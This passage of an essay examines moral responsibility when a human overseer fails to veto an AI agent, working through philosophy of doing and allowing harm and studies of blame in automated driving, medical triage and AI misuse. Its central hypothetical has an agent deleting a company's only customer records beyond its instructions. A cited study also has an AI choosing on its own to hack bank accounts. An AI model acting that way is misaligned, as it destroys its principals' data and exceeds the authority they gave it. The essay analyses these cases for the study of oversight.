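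In the deletion case, "Let it run" is the closest equivalent to the "Maintain Route" button. The control-room study is a reason to expect people to judge ending C about as harshly as A, rather than somewhere between A and B as the 1991 experiments suggested. But the study used stories about a death and measured judgments with hypothetical jail sentences, and people may react less strongly to a click in office software. The button's label probably matters too. Users routinely close notices without reading them, so a click on "Dismiss" would be much weaker evidence of what Dana had decided than a click on "Let it run".

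Overseers can foresee all this, and it may affect what they do. In the version of the case where stopping the clean-up takes the order system down for an afternoon, a veto ties Dana's name to the lost orders, but if she stays silent her name appears nowhere. Many of the takers in a similar position accepted a worse result for both players, though they gave up only 5 cents by doing so. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban expect higher stakes to strengthen the effect, if anything, but higher stakes can also mean losing more by hiding, and few people would knowingly let the only copy of the customer records disappear just to keep their name out of a log.

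Recording who opened each notice would make it harder for an overseer to avoid blame by staying silent, but the overseer could then avoid opening notices. Gärtner and Sandberg describe an experiment by Grossman in which players could choose not to learn how their decision would affect someone else. When players had to make an active choice, 25% chose ignorance, compared with 54% when they would stay ignorant by doing nothing. An unopened notice is similar to the second case, since Dana stays ignorant unless she clicks. A log that counts only opened notices could therefore turn some cases of ending B into ending D, unless the company also asks about the notices that nobody read.

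## Whether a missed veto is doing harm or allowing it

We could have a complete log of what Dana saw and clicked and still not know whether she destroyed the records or let the agent destroy them. Philosophers call this the difference between *doing* harm and *allowing* it, and many think doing harm is harder to justify. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, gives the example of a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die. Driving on seems permissible. But suppose instead that the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down the hill onto Charlie. That seems wrong, even though one man dies and two live in both cases.

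Calling Dana's silence an omission doesn't settle whether it did harm or allowed it, because it may be possible to do harm by not acting and to allow harm by acting. The philosopher Philippa Foot wrote that an actor who doesn't turn up spoils the performance, rather than allowing something else to spoil it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a donor who phones a lawyer to cancel a payment might be allowing a starving child to die, even though the call is an action, but philosophers disagree about both examples.

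### Foot and Bennett on the four endings

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and allows harm by failing to stop the sequence or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it.

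In a veto window the deletion goes ahead unless Dana intervenes, so in endings B, C and D she fails to stop a sequence already under way. Her click on "Let it run" makes no difference, because it neither starts the deletion nor keeps it going.

Ending A is harder to classify. If the sequence begins when Dana clicks Approve, she starts it. But if it began when the agent drew up its list, the gate was an obstacle and Dana removed it, which Foot counts as allowing. This is surprising because Ending A looks more like doing harm than the other endings do. Pulling the trigger of many guns also removes a barrier, and nobody thinks that the person who fires merely allows the shot.

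The philosopher Jeff McMahan's view avoids this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person who removes a barrier merely allows harm only if she provided the barrier herself and it either still needed her effort or wasn't yet working. Dana hadn't provided the gate, and it was already holding the agent back without any effort from her, so by McMahan's standard she does harm in ending A.

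Foot's account also requires the sequence to be independent of the person in some sense, and Woollard concedes that nobody has yet explained exactly which sense. The deletion is fairly independent of Dana because a colleague set up her agent. It would be much less so if she had launched the agent herself that morning.

Bennett's *Negation and Abstention* compares two cases in which a vehicle rolls down a slope and over a cliff. In the first, a man pushes it. In the second, it is already rolling and he doesn't put a rock in its way. Bennett looks for the least informative fact about the man's behaviour that completes the explanation of the crash. In the first case, that fact is that he pushed the vehicle. In the second, it is that he didn't place the rock, and it doesn't matter whether he smiled or walked away instead.

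Bennett imagines a square that contains every way the man could have moved at that moment, including staying still. A line divides the movements that would have led to the crash from those that would have prevented it. The man makes the crash happen if only a tiny part of the square leads to it and his actual movement falls there, but he allows it if nearly all of the square leads to it. There may be infinitely many movements on each side of the line, so Bennett compares how specific the descriptions of the movements are instead of counting them.

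At the gate, the records disappear only if Dana clicks Approve. If she writes an email or leaves the room instead, they survive, so she does harm in ending A. In the window, almost everything she could do leads to the loss, and only pressing stop prevents it. She therefore allows the loss in B, and also in C, since clicking "Let it run" is one of many ways of not pressing stop. Her ignorance in D doesn't change which movements would have saved the records, so she allows the loss there too.

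Ending C would be a harder case if "Let it run" started the deletion at once instead of leaving it to the timer. Most of Dana's options would still end in the loss, so by Bennett's test she would still only allow it. Frances Howard-Snyder's best-known objection to Bennett has the same structure. In her example, an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Nearly everything Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so by Bennett's test he only allows it, yet he obviously kills Victor.

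Bennett replied that the relevant outcome is Victor's death at that particular moment. Howard-Snyder then adjusted the story so that the second assassin would have killed Victor at exactly the same time. Bennett's reply works better for the changed button, because Dana's click would make the deletion happen sooner.

Critics also object to what Bennett's test implies about keeping still. In one example, Henry is in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If he doesn't move for two minutes, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, but any movement will prevent this. By Bennett's test, Henry *makes* the circuit close by keeping still. A veto window could work the same way, with any touch of the mouse or keyboard cancelling the deletion. Under the test, Dana would then count as deleting the records if she touched neither, whereas with an ordinary stop button she would only be allowing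 the loss.

Bennett accepts this sort of result. He argues that people wrongly assume stillness always leaves things as they are because it usually does. He asks readers to imagine Henry sweating and straining to keep still because he wants the circuit to close. That feels more like making something happen, but perhaps only because Henry is trying so hard. It is hard to believe that a different cancel button could turn an idle overseer from someone who allows harm into someone who does it.

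### Whether it would have happened anyway

With an ordinary stop button, then, Foot and Bennett both place a missed veto on the side of allowing. A simpler argument for the same conclusion starts from Dana's absence:

1. The agent would have deleted the records in Dana's absence.
2. Whoever leaves unchanged what would have happened in her absence only allows it.
3. So Dana only allows the deletion.

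The claim about her absence is true if she is away from her desk, but perhaps not if the company has no overseer at all. An example from Shelly Kagan suggests that the second sense of absence is the wrong one. A king's younger son wastes his inheritance and starves when his elder brother, the new king, refuses him food. The new king only lets his brother die, even though the younger brother would have inherited the throne and lived if the elder had never existed.

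The claim about leaving things unchanged is too strong, since Victor would have died in Sassan's absence too. Woollard traces the mistake to the assumption that if a person does harm, the harm wouldn't have occurred without them. She suggests asking about the person's behaviour instead of the harm. If Sassan didn't exist, it wouldn't be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. But it would still be true that he didn't shoot the second assassin, so that is an inaction.

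This improves the argument about Dana. If she were absent, it would still be true that she didn't press stop, so her contribution in ending B is an inaction. In ending C she also acts, but her click contributes nothing to the loss. We can then say that someone who contributes to harm only by an inaction merely allows it, a description that doesn't fit Sassan.

### Quinn's train

Warren Quinn accepts most of this but makes an exception that could cover Dana. His *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) defends the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. For Quinn, a person normally does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. But he thinks she can also do harm through the action of an object she controls.

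In Quinn's example, a train on automatic control is taking you to rescue five people who are about to die. You see someone trapped on the track ahead. You could stop the train, but freeing him would make you too late to save the five, so you let it go on. Quinn thinks you violate the constraint against doing harm even though you don't move, because you want the train to continue for the sake of the five. Woollard quotes him in *The New Trolley Problem* as saying that "by deliberately not stopping it, you do have it continue". If you had left the train running for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it, he thinks you would only have allowed the death.

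Dana controls the agent at least in the sense that she can stop it. Whether she wants it to continue depends on her reasons, which ending B doesn't specify. She resembles the person on the train if she lets the clean-up run because the drive is nearly full and she wants it to finish, but not if she lets it run because she is tired or assumes that a backup exists. If she would have objected to a colleague pressing stop, that would suggest she wanted the clean-up to continue. On Quinn's view, two overseers could let the same timer run out for different reasons, and one would do harm while the other allowed it.

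Woollard agrees with Quinn that a person can do harm through an object without moving, but doubts that control and intention determine when this happens. She imagines a log rolling towards her enemy. She could stop it with a large stone, but she wants him hurt and does nothing. This may be very wrong, but she doesn't seem to be doing the harm. Quinn could reply that being able to block a log is not the same as controlling it. He would then have to explain why a brake, or a stop button, gives more control than a stone.

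Intention doesn't seem necessary either. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened or distracted to swerve, people still treat the driver as doing the harm. Woollard attributes this to people seeing the car almost as an extension of the driver's body. If Dana were as closely identified with the agent as a driver is with a car, her tiredness wouldn't make the deletion any less her doing. Even in ending D, where she never opens the notice, she might count as having deleted the records.

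Bennett's more basic complaint is that Quinn doesn't explain what makes something an action. That matters less here, because clicking is clearly an action and letting a timer run out is not. The harder question is whether an overseer is more like the driver of a car or a bystander with a stone.

### The agent as Dana's instrument

Someone who sees her as the driver could argue as follows:

1. The agent deletes the records on Dana's standing permission, which she could withdraw.
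2. What a person's instrument does on her authority, while she could withdraw it, is her own doing.
3. So Dana deletes the records.

In the original story, Dana gave no such permission, because a colleague set the agent up. The argument applies more naturally to him, or to the company. The agent is then somebody else's instrument, and Dana can only stop it. That could change if she took over the agent, rewrote its instructions and decided which folders it could touch. Woollard reports a suggestion by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that people should regard a machine as working under their supervision if they can adjust its settings and switch it off. A stop button lets Dana switch the agent off but not adjust its settings.

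Even if Dana gave the standing permission, the agent might exceed it. If she told it to delete duplicates, it would not be acting on her authority when it deleted the only copy of the customer records. McMahan describes an accountant with full power of attorney who misunderstands a client and prepares to give away a tenth of the client's income. If the mistake would ruin a third person, and the client knew this but didn't phone the accountant, the client would be behaving terribly. But it seems more accurate to say that he let the accountant ruin someone than that he did it himself. The argument would need a reason to think that Dana's silence *extends* her permission to cover the records.

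The problem is different when an agent picks its own means. Dana might tell it to free up space and let it choose which folders to delete. If a human assistant chose the wrong folder, most people would say the assistant deleted it. Whether they should say the same of a program depends partly on whether a program can be a moral agent. Woollard describes a dispute about this question for driverless cars. Talbot and colleagues (2017) think such machines have no beliefs or desires and are closer to natural disasters than to people. Christian List (2021) thinks they can have both, and could be morally responsible, much as a corporation can.

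If List is right, Dana's agent might itself do the harm while she allows it. If Talbot and colleagues are right, only a human being can be the author of the deletion. A landslide has no author, even if someone fails to stop it, so Dana's failure to veto the deletion doesn't by itself make her its author. But people build and deploy agents for their own purposes, and this connects the deletion to whoever gave the instructions.

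People have long agreed that what a car does counts as something its driver does. Woollard thinks they may have to agree on new conventions about who, if anyone, does what a driverless car does. The same is probably true of the software agents that people oversee, since nobody has the same relationship to a software agent as a driver has to a car. A company could partly settle the question by telling Dana whether the agent works for her or she only monitors it.

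### Failing to undo what one has started

If Dana launched the agent herself, staying silent may be worse than allowing harm, even if it isn't the same as deleting something. The philosopher Jason Hanna discusses a woman who poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she doesn't, she allows herself to have killed him, which Hanna finds doesn't fit well as either doing harm or allowing it. Normally people should save five strangers rather than one, but she seems required to warn her own victim even if she could save five others from drowning instead. Yet it would be wrong for her to drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people were about to drink the tea.

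In the English criminal case *Fagan v Metropolitan Commissioner*, decided in 1968 and reported in 1969, the court had to decide whether leaving a car on a police officer's foot was an act or an omission. The officer had told Fagan where to park, and Fagan stopped with a wheel on the officer's foot. The magistrates could not tell whether he had driven onto it deliberately, but they found that he had deliberately left the wheel there. An assault requires the act and the intention to occur at the same time, so if Fagan's act ended when the car stopped, he may have had no guilty intention while he was acting. The majority upheld his conviction, treating the episode as one continuing act that became criminal when he knew where the wheel was and left it there. Mr Justice Bridge dissented because he could find nothing that Fagan had done after the wheel came to rest.

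In *Regina v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld Miller's conviction for arson. He had been sleeping in an empty house when his cigarette set fire to the mattress. He woke up, saw the fire, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. He told the police that he had nothing to put the fire out with. Lord Diplock saw no reason to exempt "failing to take measures that lie within one's power to counteract a danger" from criminal liability when the person created the danger and has the state of mind the offence requires.

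If Dana launched the agent and then watched the countdown, the majority's reasoning in *Fagan* would support describing her morning instruction and afternoon silence as one continuous act. That reasoning fits a car better than an agent, because Fagan's wheel stayed where he had put it, whereas the agent worked out the list of folders after Dana gave the instruction. *Miller* fits more easily because Dana started something, saw that it had become dangerous and left it alone, and no one has to pretend that she was still acting.

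Neither case helps much to show that Dana is liable in the original story, because her colleague launched the agent. If she is liable for anything, it is because of her job, as the crossing keeper Pittwood was. *Miller* also doesn't cover someone who launches an agent and never opens the notice, because she is unaware of the danger she created, like a smoker who sleeps through the fire.

### When silence counts as consent

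The example of the agent that exceeded its instructions left open whether Dana's silence could extend her permission. Political philosophers have asked a similar question about citizens, because governments often claim the consent of people who never gave it out loud. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. He thinks silence can give this right. In his example, a chairman announces at the end of a board meeting that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed to come on Tuesday.

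Simmons counts silence as consent only if the person is awake, knows what is going on and realises that the situation calls for consent. Ending D fails these conditions immediately. Ending B meets them only if the notice makes clear that the agent will take silence as a yes.

The person must also have a definite and reasonable amount of time to object, and must know how to object and when the time runs out. An hour is plenty for a short list of folders. Devin gives its users thirty seconds to respond to a plan, which might be enough for three folders but not for three hundred. A visible countdown makes the deadline clear, but not if it starts after Dana has moved to another screen.

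Objecting has to be reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board whose members can dissent only by performing a perfect back handspring, and he denies that their silence would mean anything. Clicking a stop button is easy enough, but having to find the colleague who knows the password is not.

Finally, dissent must not harm the person too severely. Being nervous of the chairman or losing a lift to the station doesn't excuse a board member's silence, but the prospect of dismissal and imprisonment would. In the original case, Dana loses nothing by vetoing. If a veto takes the order system down for an afternoon, the company bears most of the loss and she may have to answer some awkward questions, which isn't a severe consequence. If she expects to lose her job for interrupting the orders, her silence no longer counts as consent.

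A window could meet all these conditions while Dana was still making up her mind. This case is awkward for Simmons, who holds that nobody can consent unintentionally. Joseph Raz's definition covers it more easily. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz roughly requires only that people act or refrain from acting, believing that this will count as giving permission and that others will understand it that way. Dana would then consent by letting the timer run out if she knew what it meant, even if she was still undecided.

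Simmons also separates consent from behaviour that creates obligations for other reasons. John Locke claimed that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. Simmons replies that travellers don't intend to consent, though fairness or gratitude might still oblige them to obey the law. Similarly, accepting the job of overseer may oblige Dana to read the notices, but it doesn't mean she consents to every action she fails to veto.

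Simmons thinks tacit consent binds as fully as express consent, so where the conditions hold, Dana's silence in ending B is as much consent as her click in ending C. The click is only better evidence that she consented. In both endings, the customer records belong to the company, so her consent matters only if the company has let her decide what happens to them.

Consent also doesn't turn allowing into doing. If a chairman moves a meeting with the board's consent, the chairman still moves it. Dana's consent can, however, supply the missing authority when an agent exceeds its instructions. The argument that the agent is her instrument then applies again, but only for someone who already accepts that a person does whatever their instrument does on their authority. For anyone else, consent makes Dana answerable for the deletion without making it her act, and she can't fairly complain about it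 to her colleague.

### Whether the distinction matters

Bennett thinks that classifying conduct as doing or allowing harm settles nothing about right and wrong. If two people could have prevented the same harm equally easily, and everything else is the same, he sees no moral difference between the one who did it and the one who allowed it. It would be odd if Dana's guilt depended on what proportion of her possible movements would have saved the records.

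He does explain why doing harm usually seems worse. A harm was probably easy to avoid if most ways of behaving would have avoided it, and harder if most would have led to it. People deserve less blame for harms that are hard to avoid. For a single notice, harm is almost as easy to avoid in the window as at the gate, because pressing stop is about as easy as not pressing Approve. The difference is large if the agent sends a hundred notices a day, because Dana can avoid doing harm at a gate by ignoring every request, but in a veto window she has to read them all.

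Bennett is less willing to excuse a person because the harm would have happened in their absence. He argues that it is a muddle to think that a person who could have prevented something and didn't is in much the same position as a person who had nothing to do with it. The agent would have deleted the records if Dana had been at lunch, but that has no bearing on how well she behaved when she was at her desk.

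In her 2015 book, Woollard defends the moral importance of the distinction between doing and allowing harm by asking what it takes for something to belong to a person. She later summed up the argument using the example of her laptop. It isn't really hers if other people may use it whenever they like, or if she has to type strangers' work on it whenever this would help them more than it would hurt her. A constraint against doing harm stops others from interfering with what she owns, and a permission to allow harm lets her keep it for her own use. She thinks a person's body needs the same two protections to belong to that person. Neither protection is absolute, and she accepts that people must sometimes make substantial sacrifices in an emergency.

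This is a good reason to excuse strangers from some of the help they could give, but a weak reason to excuse an overseer. Dana would press stop on the company's computer, during working hours she has agreed to spend on this, and would give up almost nothing by doing so. A requirement to press it hardly threatens her ownership of her body or her belongings. So even if she only allows the loss, she lacks the main excuse for allowing harm in Woollard's argument.

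Woollard's analysis might count Dana's silence as doing harm rather than allowing it. On her account, someone does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. The fact that someone did *not* do something is usually only a background condition, but it can be substantial if it goes against what everyone takes for granted. If everyone at the company takes it for granted that the overseer stops dangerous deletions, Dana's silence could be part of the chain. This use of normal expectations is controversial. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, argues that it seems to leave her unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm.

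Quinn's defence of the distinction concerns justification more than blame. He points out that the police need less reason than a private citizen to enter someone's home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as an ordinary one. Similarly, doing harm may require a stronger justification than allowing it, while *unjustified* harms of both kinds are equally bad. In the original deletion case, Dana has no justification for approving the deletion or for letting it happen. Someone could therefore accept Quinn's theory and still judge endings A and B equally harshly.

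Quinn's theory is more relevant when a veto would take down the order system. By pressing stop, Dana would do a small harm to prevent a large one, and someone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it might hesitate. But the right he defends gives people a say over what others do to them, so it doesn't forbid a harm they would accept. Here the same company loses either an afternoon's orders or its customer records, and it would surely rather lose the orders, so Dana needn't worry about wronging it by pressing stop.

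## Blame for people who fail to override a machine

Dana's manager will judge what she did, whether she deletes the records or lets the agent delete them. Semi-automated cars are a well-studied parallel, because the person at the wheel often has to watch the machine drive and take over if it makes a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian.

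Most of these cars have a main driver and a standby driver, who monitors the main driver and is supposed to correct errors. Either can be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot drives while a human stands by, and Toyota's Guardian reverses these roles. A human on standby is in much the same position as Dana in a veto window.

The standby driver makes one of two errors in the crashes. In a *bad intervention*, an error of commission, the main driver is right to stay on course, but the standby driver swerves and hits the pedestrian. In a *missed intervention*, an error of omission, the main driver is wrong to stay on course, and the standby driver fails to swerve.

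Awad and Levine's team ran five studies in the United States. The 786 participants in Study 1 read about cars with one human and one machine driver, two human drivers, or two machine drivers. Study 2 had 779 participants and compared cars shared by a human and a machine with cars that have only one driver. The 973 participants in Study 3 read about drivers who had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Study 4 presented missed interventions to 375 people in the style of a newspaper article, and Study 5 repeated this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000.

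Participants rated, on scales that went up to 100, how blameworthy each driver was and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death. They answered the two questions similarly, so the researchers combined the answers. When the driver was a machine, participants rated either the car or the company that made it.

The averages below are for the 382 people in Study 2 who read about shared cars. Most of these averages are derived from regression results in the preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

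| Driver | If human | If machine |
|---|---|---|
| Standby driver who wrongly swerves (bad intervention) | 83.1 | 78.1 |
| Main driver who was right to stay on course (bad intervention) | 23.9 | 22.1 |
| Main driver who wrongly stays on course (missed intervention) | 72.8 | 59.5 |
| Standby driver who fails to correct the error (missed intervention) | 70.2 | 48.5 |

After a bad intervention, participants blamed the driver at fault about equally whether it was a human or a machine. The 5-point difference in the table isn't reliable after correcting for the number of tests. After a missed intervention, participants blamed the human more than the machine, whichever of them was driving.

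For a human on standby, failing to intervene scored 13 points lower than swerving into the pedestrian. That is close to the gap of 11 or 12 points in the replication of the tennis and accident stories. However, a standby driver who fails to swerve shares the fault with the main driver, whereas one who swerves into the pedestrian is the only one at fault, so some of the 13 points may reflect shared fault rather than leniency towards omissions.

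Participants also blamed a standby human who failed to stop a machine from driving into somebody almost as much as a human who drove into somebody while a standby machine failed to help (70.2 against 72.8). They evidently expected a standby driver to intervene.

### Less blame for the machine

When a human and a machine share the driving and both err, people blame the human more. They do so whether the human fails to override the machine or the human drives and the machine fails to intervene. The difference in blame therefore depends on which driver is human, not on which one fails to act, so it doesn't suggest that people see the human's failure to intervene as a commission.

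The difference also seems to come from a drop in blame for the machine. In Study 1, a machine that was driving received a blame score of 68 if another machine was on standby, but only 57.2 if a human was, although it did the same thing in both cases. A machine on standby scored 68 beside another machine and 53.4 beside a human. In Study 2, a fully automated car scored 75.6. These comparisons show that people blame a machine less when a human is present. To find out whether people treat the human's omission as a commission, researchers would have to compare it with an act by the same person that led to the same crash, with the machine making the same mistake in both cases.

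It is also uncertain how much the human's presence reduces blame for the machine. In the published article's regressions, people blamed humans about 17 points more than machines in Studies 1 and 2, and 11 points more in Study 4, but only 2.6 points more in the representative sample. Awad and Levine's team count this last result as a replication, and it is statistically reliable, but few people would notice such a small difference in a colleague's reaction.

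Blame for a human on standby barely changed, at about 70 in Study 2, 72 in Study 4 and 70 in Study 5, while the machines' scores varied much more. For Dana, the stable figure matters most because it suggests that people strongly condemn a missed intervention whatever they think of the machine.

The researchers don't know why participants blamed the machines less. Participants rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so low expectations of the machines can't explain it. They may have been unsure whether a machine can deserve blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a humanlike mind. An agent that explains its plans in fluent English might therefore attract more blame than a car.

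### A nurse who approves and a nurse who can step in

The car studies never compare approving a machine's action with failing to stop it. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an anonymised conference abstract, reports an experiment that comes much closer. A hospital uses an AI system called Astra to decide how urgently patients need care. Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. The 260 participants each read one of three versions:

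- The nurse is *in the loop*, as at an approval gate.
- The nurse is *on the loop*, as with a veto window.
- The nurse is *out of the loop* and has effectively no control once the system is running.

Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether preventing the death meant refusing permission (in the loop) or stepping in (on the loop). Both ratings differed greatly from the rating for a nurse out of the loop, who had no power to prevent the death (*d* > 1.39). A second experiment, with 520 participants, found the same general pattern.

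This is hard to reconcile with an omission effect of the usual size. With roughly 87 people per version, the first experiment would probably have detected the average effect from the meta-analysis, and the second experiment had twice as many people. Both experiments could easily have missed a much smaller difference. The abstract doesn't give the averages or a confidence interval for the comparison, so readers can't tell how small the difference must be.

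The nurse's case may also not match endings A and B closely. There is no mention in the abstract of the nurse noticing Astra's mistake. If participants assumed that she hadn't, they were comparing a careless approval with a careless failure to intervene. Dana knows in both endings that the records will be lost, and clicking Approve with that knowledge may look much more like doing harm than approving a decision without spotting the error. The nurse also faces no countdown and has a professional duty to the patient, which could narrow the gap in blame between approving and failing to intervene.

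Even so, the experiment compares the two designs more directly than any story about salad dressing does. Its result is a good reason to lower the estimate of how much more harshly people would judge Dana at a gate than in a window, especially if she approves without reading.

One explanation is that people respond to what the overseer could know and do, which is much the same in both designs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a mathematical model, not people's judgments, to measure how much a human contributes to the outcome of a partly automated process. It similarly finds that, for some systems, the human has the same share of responsibility in the loop as on the loop, because the same information passes between human and machine. But this holds only if timing is ignored, and timing can determine whether an overseer has any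 chance to respond within a veto window.

The study's setting is medical. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, also covers driving and military decisions, in three studies with 628 participants. But the humans and machines in those studies acted independently, and neither supervised the other.

### Drivers who had little chance to respond

An online experiment with 250 people tested how much ignorance, Dana's excuse in ending D, reduces blame for someone who was supposed to take over from a machine. Each participant read about one crash, in which a partially automated car drove itself for a long time without trouble and then suddenly signaled the driver to take control. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed.

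In one version, the driver was paying attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for seconds or minutes by the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind. Participants rated how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to prevent the crash, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale than an attentive driver's, and the less aware a driver seemed, the less able they thought the driver was to avoid the crash. But drivers who seemed less able to avoid it didn't seem less responsible. Participants held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, though the 99% confidence interval ran from almost zero to more than 21.

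Participants' blame did not reliably differ between drivers who had chosen to use the entertainment system and drivers who had drifted off without meaning to. Participants blamed the car and its manufacturer far less than the driver, and didn't blame them more when the driver was less able to respond. Many explained that drivers of such cars know they have to supervise them and should expect the automation to fail.

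This suggests that ignorance is a weak excuse in ending D. Dana's manager may well accept that she couldn't have stopped a deletion she didn't know about, and still blame her for not knowing. The manager might blame Dana about as much for missing the notice because her mind was elsewhere as for ignoring it. But the experiment had only 50 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference between deliberate and accidental distraction. A driver is also supposed to watch the road all the time, whereas Dana presumably has other work to do.

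The results don't imply that people would judge endings B and D alike. None of the drivers deliberately allowed a crash that they foresaw and had time to prevent. Even the attentive driver only failed to take control in an emergency. Knowledge and intention usually increase blame, so people would probably still blame Dana more in ending B than in ending D.

A short veto window could leave Dana with little chance to act. According to *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, people assign more responsibility to a human who could in theory have taken control, even if the human lacked the time or ability to do it. The paper examines two possible reasons: the human seems more of a cause, and people imagine what would have happened if the human had taken over. It also reports that people want a manual mode even when it costs more and the automatic mode is more efficient,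 so Dana might ask for a stop button and then receive more blame because she has one.

Overseers seem to care more about whether they had a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. A support system offered them six, four, two or only one of six possible actions, and in the last situation every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. If outsiders count a theoretical chance to intervene and overseers don't, they are likely to disagree about blame for a missed veto when the overseer had only a few seconds to act.

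### Hired killers and AI agents

A missed veto involves at least one more party, because somebody gave the agent its task and the agent carried it out. Research on human accomplices suggests that people put the most blame on the one who carries out the harm. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, used stories based on real criminal cases. In one, Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica and make it look like an accident. Ben attacks her, and she dies of her injuries.

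Ninety people rated both men. When the researchers converted the ratings into shares of 100, Ben received 58 for causing the death and Adam 42. For blame, Ben received 54 and Adam 46. Participants also blamed Ben more overall in three further studies, which had 256, 136 and 384 participants. American and British criminal law, by contrast, doesn't treat the person who carries out a killing as more culpable just for that reason.

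Participants blamed Ben more than Adam, even though they saw Adam as more necessary to the death. In the largest study, they estimated a 15% chance that the victim would still have died without Adam and a 23% chance without Ben, since Adam could have hired someone else. Intention mattered more than closeness to the harm. When Adam wanted Veronica dead, not just hurt, the difference in blame shrank, and in one study it was no longer detectable.

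The result changes when an AI agent takes Ben's place. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people a scenario in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. Versions of the scenario differed in how much the AI decided for itself, and participants rated both parties' blame from 0 to 100.

| What the user and the AI decide | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
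|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the user far more when the AI merely followed a harmful order, which is the opposite of how they treated Adam and Ben. They blamed the AI more when it chose the harmful method. In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to hack the accounts. Participants gave the human about 87 points of blame for carrying out the order and the AI 57 for giving it. When both parties knowingly took part in the crime, people blamed the human more than the AI in either role.

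In the deletion case, Dana's colleague is like the user who gives the AI a harmless goal, because the colleague asked for a tidy drive and the agent chose which folders to delete. These results suggest that people would blame the agent more than the colleague, though deleting the wrong folder is less obviously wrong than robbing a bank.

Dana is neither the instigator nor the executor, since her job is to intervene between them. When she clicks Approve in ending A, she knows what the agent will do and authorises it, so she resembles the user who ordered the hacking, except that the idea wasn't hers. In ending B she knows the same thing but gives no order. Neither set of studies included anyone who could have stopped the harm and knowingly stayed silent. Cheung and colleagues list failures to intervene as a subject for future research.

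If intention matters as much for overseers as it did for Adam, people will care more about whether Dana was willing to lose the records than about whether she clicked. Blame in A and B would then be more similar, and blame in both would differ from blame in D.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects a machine, and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by giving way in a crash. According to The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?*, she claims that human operators take the blame when complex automated systems fail. The blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what went wrong.

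In two real crashes, neither the car nor its human driver braked in time. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. According to Awad and Levine's team, a rumour spread in the press that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability, while the back-up driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

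Elish's idea combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that operators get more blame than their control over the machine warrants. The experiments on distracted drivers and manual modes support this fairly well, as do four experiments on AI-assisted lending with 1,801 participants in total. When a lending decision went wrong, participants held the human decision maker about 10 points out of 100 more responsible if that person had worked with an AI than with another person.

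The evidence is mixed on the other claim, that this blame protects somebody else. The drop in blame for machines that share control of a car with a human supports it, although the drop may be very small in the general population. But people are often willing to blame several parties at once. In the second experiment on the hospital's AI system, participants read either that the system met two conditions for meaningful human control or that it didn't. The conditions were that it responded to the considerations that the people involved thought decisive, and that its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood it. Participants assigned more responsibility to the hospital's IT staff and board when the system failed to meet these conditions, but the responsibility they assigned to the nurse did not detectably change.

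So the nurse didn't shield her superiors from blame for a badly designed system the way a crumple zone shields a car's passengers from the force of a crash. In this experiment, her superiors could receive more blame without her receiving less.

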